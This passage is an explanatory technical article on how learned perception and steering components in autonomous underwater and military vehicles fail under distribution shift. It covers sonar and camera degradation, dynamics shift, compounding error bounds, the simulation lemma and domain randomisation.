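# How learned controllers in military and undersea vehicles cope with environmental change

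## Learned control in military and undersea vehicles

An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) is an uncrewed, untethered craft that carries its own power, sensors and computer and completes a mission without continuous human steering. Navies often call it an unmanned underwater vehicle (UUV). Scientists and survey companies use AUVs to map the seabed and inspect pipelines, and navies use them for reconnaissance and to search for mines. Some AUVs, like some military aircraft, surface vessels and ground vehicles, contain learned components, which engineers fit to recorded data or simulated experience instead of writing the rules by hand. A learned component may label objects in a sonar image, or it may steer the vehicle. In either role, it can fail when the water, seabed, payload or weather differs from what its training covered. How it fails, and what might prevent the failure, depends largely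 on what it does in the vehicle.

### The control loop of one vehicle

A torpedo-shaped AUV might scan a harbour floor with sonar by running parallel lines above it. Its computer repeats the same cycle many times a second.

The cycle starts with the sensors. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI) operates a small AUV of this shape. WHOI's *REMUS 100* page lists an inertial navigation system, which tracks turns and accelerations; a Doppler instrument, which uses sound to measure motion through the water; a multibeam sonar; a GPS receiver; and satellite, wifi and acoustic links. The GPS receiver works only at the surface because seawater absorbs the signal.

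Below the surface, software has to infer the vehicle's position, speed and attitude from its own motion. This step, called state estimation, usually uses a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the new state from the last one and the inertial readings, then corrects the prediction towards a second measurement, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. The second measurement often comes from a Doppler velocity log (DVL), which bounces sound off the seabed to measure speed. *Seamless Underwater Navigation with Limited Doppler Velocity Log Measurements* (2024) draws on nine missions in the Mediterranean by an AUV whose DVL was accurate to about 0.02 metres per second. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second, the bias the paper assumes, puts the position estimate 36 metres off after an hour unless an outside reference corrects it.

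The next stage is planning, which happens on two timescales. *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Vishwakarma, Bedmutha and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a global planner, which lays out a route on an existing chart, from a sensor-based planner, which revises the next stretch of that route when the sonar detects an obstacle. Planning produces a target heading, depth and speed.

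The inner loop turns those targets into movement. It is the fast, low-level control that compares the desired heading, depth and speed with the estimated ones and sets the rudder, elevators and thruster accordingly. In most AUVs a PID controller does this job. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative, after the three quantities that the controller adds up. With *e* as the heading error in degrees:

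rudder angle = Kp × *e* + Ki × (accumulated *e*) + Kd × (rate of change of *e*)

*Low-level Control Systems of AUVs*, an MIT lecture by Randeni (2026), builds up the PID formula one term at a time for a vehicle whose rudder turns at most 20 degrees to either side. With the proportional term alone and Kp at 1.0, a heading error of 50 degrees produces a command for 50 degrees of rudder. The rudder goes to its limit, and the AUV turns fast, overshoots, and swings back just as hard. Lowering Kp to 0.2 reduces the command to 10 degrees and shrinks the overshoot without removing it. Adding a derivative term with Kd at 0.5 reduces the rudder angle as the error shrinks. Raising Kd to 2.0 stops the overshoot, but the rudder flutters and the vehicle settles slightly off its target heading. The integral term corrects the remaining error, because even a small error accumulates until the rudder moves.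 The three gains the designer chooses suit one vehicle in one configuration.

At the end of the cycle, the fins and thrusters act on the water. The same command, such as ten degrees of rudder, has different effects at different speeds and loads. Randeni points out that a rudder on a stationary AUV produces no turning force because no water flows past it. A torpedo-shaped vehicle also cannot move straight up or sideways, so it has to pitch or turn its nose and drive forward.

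Learned components can sit at any stage of this cycle. One neural network can label the sonar images, and another can improve the state estimate. For example, Vishwakarma and colleagues mention BeamsNet, which refines the velocity measurements from a DVL. A learned planner can choose the route, and a learned controller can replace the PID loop and send commands straight to the thrusters.

### Policies and simulation training

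A learned controller of that last kind is a policy, a trained function that turns what the vehicle observes into commands. Policies are usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually adjusts the policy to earn more. Paudel (2022) explains in *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift* that researchers mostly do this in simulation because real data are expensive, the algorithms need a great deal of experience, and mistakes made in simulation break nothing.

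Cai, Chang and Girdhar (2024), in *Learning to Swim*, show the whole procedure on CUREE, a research AUV with six thrusters. Their policy is a small two-layer neural network. It takes in 17 numbers (the distance to the target position along three axes, the desired and actual orientation, and the speeds of travel and rotation) and puts out six thruster commands. The reward at each step is

r = λx e^(−‖x‖²) + λq e^(−|θ|) + λp e^(−‖a‖²)

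where x is the remaining distance to the target, θ the remaining angle, a the vector of thruster commands, and the λs are weights. Each exponential equals 1 when its quantity is zero and falls towards 0 as the quantity grows, so the policy earns most by sitting on target with little effort. The researchers ran 2,048 simulated vehicles in parallel on one graphics processor, in episodes of three seconds, and training took 10 to 20 minutes.

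Cai and colleagues then ran the policy on the real vehicle in a tank with no further training, which is called zero-shot transfer. The difference between a policy's performance in simulation and on the physical vehicle is called the sim-to-real gap. When a person dragged CUREE aside with a stick, the policy, issuing about 20 commands a second, brought it back. The vehicle settled slightly off target, most visibly in pitch and in one horizontal direction. Cai and colleagues judged the results comparable to those of a PID controller, but they described their hand tuning of that controller as done "naively", so the comparison is a fairly weak test.

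### Fielded vehicles and research vehicles

Public sources describe vehicles in service as using learning almost entirely for recognition. Automatic target recognition is software that finds and labels objects of interest in sonar or camera data. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the US Navy had put such software on underwater drones already deployed in the Indo-Pacific, and that an official of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit credited it with halving the time needed to search the seabed for mines. Sailors still review the images. Slides by Captain Cameron Chen of the US Navy present the Mk 18 family of UUVs as the leading case for such software. The Mk 18 is a fielded system, and NAVSEA's *Navy and Industry Partners Complete Production Mk 18 Unmanned Underwater Vehicle Systems* (2023) announced the end of production of its Mod 2 version under a formal acquisition programme.

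Commercial fleets have since adopted onboard recognition too. In November 2026 the survey company Bedrock announced that its AUVs now run its own recognition model on board, and people review the results in real time, according to Seapower Magazine's *Bedrock Ocean Exploration Launches Onboard Automated Target Recognition with Real-Time Human Review* (2026). Kongsberg, which makes the HUGIN AUV for navies and industry, describes one of the vehicle's modes as a complex "if – then" decision tree that fixes every action in advance. It has also demonstrated a HUGIN that classified mine-like objects during a mission.

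Navy laboratories let recognition software change what a vehicle does next. *Advanced Autonomy for UUV-Based Synthetic Aperture Sonar* (Todd, Rodriguez-Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a medium-sized test UUV with recognition software placed between its sonar processing and its autonomy software. A trained classifier separates small objects of interest from clutter, and its detections can prompt the planner to create a new task, such as a closer look. The same vehicle finds cables and pipelines by edge detection and line fitting, without a trained classifier. A NAVSEA project feeds sonar and camera data from another test vehicle into a learned detector of physical damage. The only learning the Navy describes in either project is in perception.

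Learned steering appears on research platforms. *CORL-AUV* (2026) lists several recent cases, including a position controller called Swim4Real that used 39% less energy than PID in water trials, and a policy for the BlueROV2 Heavy, a small commercial vehicle, that took under three minutes to train. The BlueROV2 team had to add an integral term, which PID controllers also use, to remove a steady error. Faster simulators explain much of the recent activity. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits simulators that run on graphics processors with making large-scale training across many vehicles practical. Onboard computing power is less of an obstacle than it may seem. The CUREE policy ran on the vehicle's own computer, although Vishwakarma and colleagues list computing power as a limit on learned planners.

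Fielded undersea vehicles probably mostly pair conventional control with learned recognition, but this is an inference. Two papers support the part about control. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) calls line-of-sight guidance, which steers towards a point a little way ahead on the path, combined with PID or sliding-mode control "the reference approach" for AUV path following. (Sliding-mode control is a conventional method designed to tolerate poorly known dynamics.) Cai and colleagues describe PID, together with floats on top and weights below for stability, as the common arrangement. Both papers discuss AUVs in general, and neither surveys naval fleets. Bloomberg's report does not cover how the Navy's drones steer, though it mentions tests of learning algorithms that help them navigate the ocean floor. The US Government Accountability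 Office left classified details of the Navy's systems and their enabling technologies out of *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), so a learned inner loop could be in service without any public record. The same report found that the Navy had had limited success in moving robotic systems from research into acquisition programmes, which makes widespread use of such a new technique unlikely.

### Distribution shift

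Recognition software and steering policies share a weakness: both depend on a resemblance between training and use. For recognition, let x be an input, such as a sonar image, and y the correct answer, such as "mine" or "rock". The training examples follow a probability distribution p(x,y), which gives the chance of meeting each pairing of image and answer. The pairs that the vehicle meets in deployment follow a distribution q(x,y). Distribution shift means that the two differ:

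q(x,y) ≠ p(x,y)

Since p(x,y) = p(x) p(y|x), a change in the environment can affect which inputs appear, which answer is right for a given input, or both. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, define covariate shift as a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays the same. A mine-hunting vehicle encounters covariate shift when it moves from a sandy bay to a rocky one, because the images change but the correct label for an image of a mine is still "mine".

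Steering needs a fuller description because each command affects what the vehicle encounters next. Let s be the vehicle's state, which consists of its position, attitude and velocity. The sensors produce an observation o with probability O(o|s), the observation function. The policy responds with an action a, and the vehicle moves to a new state s' with probability P(s'|s,a), the transition function. Observation shift is a change in O, which can produce unfamiliar sensor readings in a familiar state. Dynamics shift is a change in P, so the same command in the same state no longer moves the vehicle as it did in training, even if the sensors are accurate. A policy trained in a simulator and used at sea usually faces both shifts.

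Under water, observation shift often comes from the seabed. A Marine Corps major who led the Navy's recognition project told Bloomberg that identifying objects on sand differs from identifying them on rock or among debris. A Navy SBIR call for research proposals, *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, describes the same problem in coastal waters, where software built for uniform seabeds with little marine life has trouble telling targets from clutter. A drone that uses a camera to find its landing site may have trained on summer images and arrive over snow. On the ground, Hodge and colleagues describe a vision model that trained on daytime pictures and has to work at night.

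Adding an instrument to an underwater vehicle can cause a dynamics shift. Cai and colleagues note that operators often bolt extra housings to an AUV, which adds volume and can move the centre of buoyancy relative to the centre of mass, changing the force that keeps the vehicle upright. Ice on an aircraft's wings also causes a dynamics shift, because the same elevator angle and throttle then produce less lift and more drag. When a ground vehicle drives from dry gravel onto wet clay, its wheels slip, and a steering command that used to turn it now sends it straight on. Some events change observations and dynamics together. A storm at sea, for example, clouds the water with sediment and strengthens the current.

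### Why the sea is a hard case

Water makes both kinds of shift more likely and harder to correct. It is roughly 800 times as dense as air, and a vehicle that speeds up must also accelerate some of the surrounding water, an effect known as added mass. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026) add in *Underwater Embodied Intelligence for Autonomous Robots* that drag is nonlinear and that motion along one axis can cause motion along others. These effects depend on the vehicle's shape and on local conditions, so a model fitted to one vehicle at one site may not suit another.

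The vehicle also has trouble detecting changes. Without satellite positioning, it cannot easily tell a current pushing it sideways from an error in its velocity estimate. Cameras lose range quickly in murky water. Sonar reaches further, but its data, as Vishwakarma and colleagues describe, are sparse and noisy, making it hard to tell terrain from moving obstacles.

An operator also cannot readily take over when a controller fails. Optical links carry hundreds of megabits per second, but often over no more than a few metres. Acoustic links reach up to 20 kilometres at low data rates, and sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres per second. At full range, a message and its reply take about 27 seconds, and a vehicle moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 40 metres in that time. A pilot on shore cannot steer with that delay, so any system that corrects a failing controller has to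 be on board.

Trials at sea need a boat, a crew and tolerable weather, and a vehicle that fails at depth may be lost. Developers therefore have little real-world data to train on and few chances to test a controller in the conditions that worry them most. They rely more on simulation as a result, but with so little real data to compare it against, they have difficulty finding the simulator's errors.

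### Six views on prevention and containment

Researchers and engineers differ on where to put the effort. Six views cover most of the work:

- Training should cover many simulated conditions, through domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's parameters during training so that the policy learns to handle a range of them.
- The simulator's physics must be right first, which calls for better fluid models and for system identification, the estimation of a vehicle's physical parameters from measurements of its motion.
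- The controller should adapt during the mission, as the vehicle's own responses reveal a new payload, a current or a damaged thruster.
- Conventional control should do most of the work, with learning confined to recognition or to limited corrections of a controller that engineers can analyse.
- The vehicle should detect unfamiliar conditions and hand over, by means of out-of-distribution detection, which recognises at run time that an input differs from the training data, and run-time assurance, in which a monitor can replace the learned controller with a simpler trusted one.
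- Developers should retrain models quickly on field data, an approach that owes much to wartime experience with drones.

A single vehicle can combine several of these methods. For example, a policy trained across randomised simulations can steer under a monitor that can return control to a PID loop.

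## Why performance falls when conditions change

The six views differ on remedies but agree on the causes. A trained component is reliable only near its training data, and it may depend on cues that are informative only there. A steering policy is also fitted to how the vehicle responded during training, so its commands are wrong when that response changes. Because each command affects what the vehicle meets next, one error can lead to others.

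### Extrapolation

Training adjusts a function until its outputs match the examples. The examples constrain the function's outputs only for similar inputs. For very different inputs, the outputs depend on the type of function the designer chose.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose that the drag on a vehicle is 10v² newtons at a speed of v metres per second, and that an engineer fits a straight line through the origin to trials spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 metres per second. The best line is 3.75v. Within the trial range its error is at most about 0.6 newtons, and noise in the measurements could hide the curve. At 1.5 metres per second the line predicts 5.6 newtons, while the true drag is 22.5. A neural network can fit the curve within the trial range, but one built from the common ReLU units joins straight segments, so far enough outside the range it also continues in a straight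 line.

Hodge and colleagues list several reasons why training data can fail to cover the conditions of use: faults in the vehicle, such as a camera that starts to blur or a sensor mounting that comes loose; weather beyond what the designers expected; and sampling bias, which arises when some conditions are too costly or dangerous to record. Sampling bias is a particular problem at sea. *SCTD 3.0* (Zhang, 2026) describes collecting images with synthetic aperture sonar, which combines the echoes of many pulses along the vehicle's track into one sharp picture. The method works only if the vehicle moves slowly and very steadily. A day's work often yields a few dozen usable images, and rough seas can ruin them all. A collection built this way will probably contain a much larger share of calm days than a navy can expect in use.

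Training data also has gaps well inside its range. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a rare traffic sign that appears in only a few training images. The network may never learn the sign, even though it falls within the conditions the designers planned for.

Extrapolation sometimes works. *Deep Neural Networks for Marine Debris Detection in Sonar Images* (2019) describes two networks that mark the parts of a sonar image likely to contain an object. When the test image showed a wrench, which was unlike anything in the training set, one network responded strongly and the other gave it a lower score than it gave familiar objects. The images had no labels, so the assessment was by eye. The test shows that a network can detect an unfamiliar object but does not measure how often it will.

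When companies asked about a US Navy SBIR call for better recognition software, the Navy answered that sensors would probably change over time. It did not expect an algorithm to work on datasets outside its training, and it would evaluate each product on the type of sensor used to train it. The call instead asked for software that could take in new data quickly.

### Cues that held only in training

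A recognition model can also fail on inputs that look familiar. Training strengthens any feature that separates the labels in the examples, even one unrelated to the object. If every mine in the training images lies on smooth sand and every harmless rock lies on rough ground, a network could label every image correctly from the background texture alone. That network would miss mines on a rocky seabed.

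This worry is realistic because sonar datasets have covered a narrow range of conditions. Zhang describes early naval collections as showing a few types of mine on flat sand, with the sonar at a fixed frequency and angle to the seabed. Most later datasets still cover only flat sand or mud.

Acoustic shadows are a less dependable cue than they seem on flat sand. An object on the seabed returns a bright echo and blocks sound from reaching the ground behind it, which leaves a dark patch, or shadow. Recognition software uses both. On flat sand the shadow has a clean outline that reveals the object's shape, but undulating ground can distort or hide it, and an object suspended above the bottom may have no visible shadow nearby. Zhang names weak or absent shadows as a cause of failure in methods that rely on them.

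The usefulness of a cue can also depend on the sonar's frequency. Zhang's dataset holds more than 10,000 images taken at 240 or 450 kilohertz, and a separate detector was trained on the images from each frequency. Some of the targets resonate, which adds a distinctive pattern to the echo. Detectors were scored by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. At 240 kilohertz resonance helped, and resonant cones scored 0.981. At 450 kilohertz resonant cones scored 0.665, compared with 0.906 for ordinary cones, and resonant cylinders scored 0.362, compared with 0.873 for ordinary cylinders. The 450-kilohertz detector mistook 52% of the resonant cylinders for background.

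Zhang suggests that water and sediment weaken the resonant signal at the higher frequency. Scarce data may also explain part of the drop, since the 450-kilohertz set contained only 31 resonant cones and 39 resonant cylinders. Zhang reports that models lose much of their accuracy when trained at one frequency and tested at the other, but the paper gives detection scores only for models trained and tested at the same frequency.

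### What water does to a camera image

Water absorbs light, and particles in the water scatter it. Of the light that leaves an object towards a camera d metres away, the share that arrives without being absorbed or deflected is

e^(−cd)

where c, the attenuation coefficient, measures how quickly that water removes light. Take c as 0.2 per metre for fairly clear water and 2 per metre for a murky harbour. At a distance of one metre, 82% of the light arrives in the clear water and 14% in the harbour. At three metres the figures are 55% and 0.25%. A vehicle that inspects a harbour wall and drifts two metres further away therefore loses almost the whole image, while in clear water it would hardly matter.

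Colour and contrast change as well. Water absorbs red light faster than blue, so the same object looks bluer from further away, and algae turn the scene green. Particles between the camera and the object reflect light from the vehicle's lamp back into the lens. This makes the image hazy, and a stronger lamp brightens the haze along with the object.

In *Why Domain Matters*, Wille, Miller and colleagues (2026) measured how much underwater conditions affect detectors. They combined three public collections into 18,852 images of sea urchins, sea cucumbers, scallops and starfish, sorted the images by visibility, brightness, colour and other properties, and trained three types of detector on a mixture of all the conditions. Average precision was 17 points lower (on a scale of 100) in low visibility than in high visibility, and 10 points lower in dark scenes than in bright ones.

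Unfamiliarity cannot explain all of that gap, because the training set contained murky images. High-visibility images made up only about a tenth of the total, yet the detectors did better on them. Murky water removes information from the picture. Performance at a new site can therefore fall both because the model has not seen such images before and because the images contain less information. More varied training can reduce only the loss due to unfamiliarity, since it cannot restore the missing information.

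Wille and colleagues also found that an apparent effect of one condition can easily come from another. Although blue-tinted images were underrepresented in training, the detectors scored about 20 points higher on them than on naturally coloured ones. This is probably because 60% of the blue images had high visibility. Counterintuitively, the detectors scored about 15 points lower on plain backgrounds than on complex ones, because almost all the plain backgrounds came from murky water that had hidden the detail. A developer who saw only the colour or background scores could easily misjudge what data to collect next.

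Murky water also confuses the people who label the images. When professionals relabelled 4,260 images from one of the collections, the number of marked animals rose from 34,433 to 72,982. Wille and colleagues divided the number of corrections in each image by the number of original labels, and this ratio averaged 2.3 in low visibility and 1.2 in high visibility. Missing labels teach a detector in training that a half-hidden urchin is background, and in testing they cause correct detections to be counted as false alarms.

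### Seabed, marine life and sonar

Sonar images depend heavily on the seabed. Mud, sand, gravel and rock reflect sound differently, so the background around an object changes from site to site. Gravel and rock return strong echoes that overlap with those of targets and cause false alarms. Sediment that partly buries an object weakens its echo and hides part of its outline. In Zhang's tests at 240 kilohertz, spheres had the lowest score, 0.423, while rings, which keep their central hole in the image, scored 0.900. A sphere has a blurred shadow and sinks easily into rippled sand, and the part still visible resembles the random bright points that a seabed produces.

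Marine growth changes both an object and its surroundings. Guerneve, Loizou and colleagues (2024), in *Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing*, mapped its effect on detection by side-scan sonar, which images a strip of seabed on either side of the vehicle. Most of the team worked at SeeByte, a company that makes software for mine-hunting AUVs. Their program inserts a simulated object at a random place in a sonar image, runs the recognition software, and records whether the software finds the object. Repeating this many times produces a map of the chance of detection at each point. In their example, the chance was lower over marine growth than over flat seabed, and it fell with distance from the vehicle, where shadows lengthen and cover more of the bottom. The map also depended on the vehicle's heading, because an object hidden from one side may be visible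 from another. The team concluded that two passes at right angles are needed for a full picture.

The most direct way to measure the effect of a new site is to train a model at some sites and test it at others. *Machine Learning for Shipwreck Segmentation from Side Scan Sonar Imagery* (2024) provides a public test of this kind, using real sonar images of wreck sites in Lake Huron. The dataset has 286 images, 161 of which contain a wreck, and the task is to mark which pixels belong to the ship. The paper compares six networks, averaging each one's scores over the test sites. The main score is overlap, which is the area marked as wreck by both the network and the human label, divided by the area marked by either, so a perfect answer scores 1. The weakest network averaged 0.212 and found 30% of the wreck pixels, while the best averaged 0.445 and found 65%.

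Those results are poor for a vehicle that has to find things, but the change of site may not be the only reason. Old wrecks are hard to outline anywhere because many have collapsed and spread across the bottom. To isolate the effect of changing sites, an experimenter also needs scores on new images of the training sites.

Simulated sonar makes it easier to separate the effect of difficult conditions from the effect of incomplete training, because the experimenter controls the seabed. De Bodinat, Guerneve and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity-based data mining for online domain adaptation of a sonar ATR system*, generated 160 combinations of seabed and sensor noise and placed cones, cylinders and wedges in some of the images. They trained a recognition model on 49 of the simplest combinations, mostly flat or gently rippled ground, because these resembled the small amount of real data they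 had. On missions drawn from the wider range, each with a single combination of seabed and noise, the model averaged 81.3 points of average precision. Retraining during the mission, on newly labelled images and similar older ones, raised that by up to 7.1 points. Retraining did not make the seabeds or objects any easier, so up to about seven points of the original shortfall came from what the model had not yet learned. Real seabeds vary in more ways than these simulated ones, so the gap there could be much larger.

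A newer result on the same wrecks suggests that some learning carries over between sites. *BenthicDINO* (2026) describes a network that first learned general features of sonar images from seabed surveys made elsewhere, with a different sonar and no examples of man-made structures. On the Lake Huron test it did better than all six of the earlier networks, which had trained on the lake's images at every stage. Its final stage, which decides what counts as a wreck, did train on the lake's labels. Knowledge of the texture of sonar images may therefore transfer more readily than knowledge of what counts as a target. This is encouraging for a navy with many unlabelled surveys and few labelled mines, although wrecks are much larger than mines.

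### Wrong expectations of the vehicle's response

Dynamics shift can make a steering policy miss its target even with perfect sensor readings.

Buoyancy gives a case simple enough to work out by hand. The water pushes a submerged vehicle upwards with a force equal to the weight of the water it displaces. A vehicle with a volume of 0.025977 cubic metres, a figure borrowed from the simulated vehicle in *CORL-AUV*, displaces 25.90 kilograms of fresh water at 997 kilograms per cubic metre. If the vehicle has exactly that mass, it neither rises nor sinks. Sea water has a density of about 1,025, so the same vehicle now displaces 26.63 kilograms. The extra upward force is

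(1,025 − 997) × 0.025977 × 9.81 ≈ 7.1 newtons

Suppose that the policy learned to hold depth in fresh water. At the target depth it had nothing to push against, so it learned to give no thrust there, and to push back harder the further the vehicle strayed. Close to the target it then acts much like a spring. With a stiffness of 20 newtons per metre, the vehicle rises until the spring force matches the extra lift:

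offset = 7.1 ÷ 20 ≈ 0.36 metres

The vehicle stays 0.36 metres too shallow. Its depth sensor reports the error correctly at every step, and the policy responds as it learned to. An integral term would remove the offset by building up 7.1 newtons of thrust, but a policy that receives only the present state has no such term.

The stiffness is chosen for illustration. At 100 newtons per metre the offset would be 7 centimetres, and at 10 it would be 71. Crews normally re-ballast a vehicle when they move it from fresh water to the sea, adding about 0.7 kilograms in this case. They cannot do so during a mission, and a vehicle that crosses a river mouth may go through much of the same change in density. The full change is 2.8% of the vehicle's buoyancy, which is more than the 1% or 2% variation in volume that *CORL-AUV* used in training, so even training with that variation would not have covered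 it.

An offset of this kind is a mild fault, because it stops growing. A change in the strength of the vehicle's response can be more serious. Imagine a policy that, at each step, commands a turn meant to remove 80% of the heading error. If the vehicle responds as expected, an error of 10 degrees becomes 2 degrees, then 0.4. If it responds g times as strongly as expected, each step multiplies the error by

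1 − 0.8g

With g at 2 the factor is −0.6, so the vehicle overshoots from side to side but settles. With g at 2.6 the factor is −1.08, and each swing is wider than the last. The force on a rudder grows roughly with the square of speed, so a vehicle travelling at 1.6 times its training speed could reach a g of about 2.6. This calculation leaves out a real vehicle's inertia and damping, but conventional controllers tuned for a weak response can also become unstable when the response is strong.

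### Feedback and compounding error

The widening swings are an example of feedback, in which a policy's errors determine the situations it faces next. Feedback can also put a vehicle in situations outside the range of its training data, even when the environment has not changed.

Suppose a policy learns to follow a seabed cable by copying recordings of a skilled pilot, a method called imitation learning. The pilot kept the cable near the middle of the camera image, so the recordings contain few examples of it near the edge. One slightly wrong command moves the cable towards the edge, where the policy has had less training, so its next command is likely to be worse. After a few more commands, the cable is out of view.

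Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, measured in the situations that the expert encounters. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. If J is the expected total cost, then

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

If mistakes had no lasting effect, a controller with error rate ε would incur an expected penalty of at most Tε over T steps, or one unit per expected mistake. The bound is T²ε because a single mistake may spoil every step that follows. With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the maximum is 0.1 units without lasting effects and 10 with them. A vehicle that issues 20 commands a second completes 100 steps in five seconds.

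Some tasks do produce errors on the order of this worst-case bound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a prediction task in which each output is the next input, so a wrong output makes the following ones wrong until another error happens to cancel it. With the same error rate and length, the paper's formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes. The bound soon becomes uninformative as tasks get longer. After 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds, it allows an extra cost of 1,000, the most any policy could incur.

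Whether errors compound depends largely on whether the vehicle can recover from them. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert could get back on course within a few steps, u is small. With u at 5, the cost in the example falls from 10 to 0.5. This bound requires ε to be the error rate in the situations that the policy itself gets into, so Ross and colleagues propose letting the policy steer during training while the expert supplies the right action for each situation the policy reaches. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, even this kind of consultation brings no improvement. The two results are compatible because advice after a mistake is of little use when nothing can undo it. Many AUVs can recover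 more easily, since floats on top and weights below right a vehicle that tips over, and a few seconds of poor steering in open water do little harm. Beside a reef or under ice, a vehicle may be unable to recover from even one mistake.

Most of the learned steering described so far comes from reinforcement learning in a simulator, without an expert. The policy makes its own mistakes during training and practises recovering from them. But it practises on the simulator's physics, and errors in the physics can also compound. The standard result on this is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. It concerns a policy's value, which is the total reward the policy can expect when the weight given to each step's reward is γ times the weight of the step before. The factor γ is called the discount. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value is at most 1/(1 −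 γ), which is 100 for the discount of 0.99 that *CORL-AUV* used.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the lemma as follows. Run one policy in the simulator and on the real vehicle. The two values differ by at most

εR/(1 − γ) + γεT/(2(1 − γ)²)

Here εR is the largest error in the simulator's rewards. The transition error, εT, is the sum of the absolute differences between the simulator's probabilities for the next state and the true ones. It is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 2 if they do not overlap, and the lemma requires the limit to hold in every state. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) writes the difference in value as a discounted sum of one-step prediction errors along the vehicle's real path. The second term contains a square because the discounted number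 of steps is 1/(1 − γ) and each error can affect all future reward, which is also worth up to 1/(1 − γ).

Lobel and Parr found that the lemma greatly overstates the loss when the transition error is large. It assumes that the simulator can misplace the same share of probability at every step without limit, until it has misplaced more than all of it. They tracked instead how much the simulated and real futures still overlap, and derived a smaller bound. For a discount of 0.99 and no error in the rewards, the two formulas give these limits, out of a maximum value of 100:

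| Transition error | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| 0.02 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 495 | 83 |

Lobel and Parr prove that no smaller bound is possible under the same assumptions, using a pair of two-state worlds. In one, the agent stays forever in a state that gives full reward. In the other, it has a small chance at each step of moving to a state that gives none and that it can never leave, so the worst case, as with imitation, is a mistake the agent cannot recover from.

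These figures apply to a single policy in two worlds. A developer usually wants to know how much performance is lost on the real vehicle by using the best policy for the simulator instead of the best policy for the vehicle. Lobel and Parr show that this loss is at most twice the figure for a single policy, because the simulator may overestimate the performance of the first policy and underestimate that of the second.

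Engineers can rarely use the lemma to certify a vehicle. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the largest error over all states and actions is hard to assess in practice. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version that averages the error over the states the policy visits in the simulator. Under that version, inaccurate physics for a vehicle lying on its side does no harm if the policy never puts the vehicle in that position, but a strong current might put it there.

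The transition error also ignores distance because it measures only the overlap between probabilities, a weakness that matters particularly for physical vehicles. If a simulator without random noise predicts a position one millimetre from the true one, the two predictions do not overlap, and the transition error takes its maximum value of 2. With such a simulator in the buoyancy example, Lobel and Parr's formula would allow the extra lift to reduce the value by up to 99 of its 100 units. The actual loss is far smaller. In the reward that Cai and colleagues used for CUREE, the position term is e^(−‖x‖²), which falls from 1 to 0.88 when x is 0.36 metres, a loss of about 12%.

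## The view that training should cover many simulated conditions

The simulation lemma compares the real vehicle with a single simulated one, and every difference between them adds to the policy's possible loss of performance. Domain randomisation instead trains the policy on thousands of simulated vehicles that differ in mass, volume, balance or drag, so the real vehicle has to resemble only some of them. *Sim-To-Real Transfer for Underwater Wireless Optical Communication Alignment Policy between AUVs* (Weng, Matsuda and colleagues, 2022) repeats the method's original promise that, with enough variety in the simulator, the real world may look to the model like "just another variation".

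The case for randomisation is strongest for vehicles that are hard to measure, as most undersea ones are. In *Sim2Swim*, Fosso, Amundsen and colleagues (2025) point out that the appendages and cavities of a typical inspection vehicle make its drag and added mass hard to identify, and that PID gains often need retuning between deployments. Randomisation requires only a range that contains the true values. It can work without data from the real vehicle, and nobody has to adjust the finished policy at sea. When Cai and colleagues tested CUREE in their tank, it carried a payload their simulator did not model, and they had not measured its centre of mass or buoyancy. It still returned to its position after each push.

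The method comes from robot vision. Sadeghi and Levine in 2016, and Tobin and colleagues in 2017, trained networks on simulated camera images and then used the networks on real robots. They varied the look of the simulated scenes so widely that a network could not depend on any one appearance. In the original form of the method, as *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) describes it, the developer picks a broad range for each parameter and draws values from it uniformly. Other researchers soon varied physical properties such as mass and friction instead of colour and texture. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) credits randomisation with a part in several drones that learned to fly in simulation, although most of the evidence it reviews comes from robot arms, hands and legs.

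### Average and worst-case training

Let ξ stand for the simulator's physical parameters, and V(π, ξ) for the value (expected total reward) of a policy π on a vehicle with those parameters. The developer chooses a probability distribution p over ξ. Training then searches for the policy with the highest average value on vehicles drawn from p:

maximise over π: E[V(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p

Worst-case training judges a policy by the vehicle on which it does worst:

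maximise over π: the minimum of V(π, ξ) over every ξ in the permitted set

These objectives can favour different policies. Suppose again that a vehicle turns g times as strongly as expected, where g is 1 for 95% of the simulated vehicles and 2.6 for the other 5%. At each step, a brisk policy commands a turn that would remove 80% of the heading error if g were 1, and a gentle policy commands one that would remove 50%. After one step, the brisk policy leaves 20% of the error on the ordinary vehicles and 108% on the rare ones, an average of 24%. The gentle policy leaves 50% and 30%, an average of 49%. Training on the average error would therefore select the brisk policy, while training on the worst case would select the gentle one. In a longer test of ten steps, the brisk policy more than doubles the error on the rare vehicles, and the gentle policy then has the lower average error as well.

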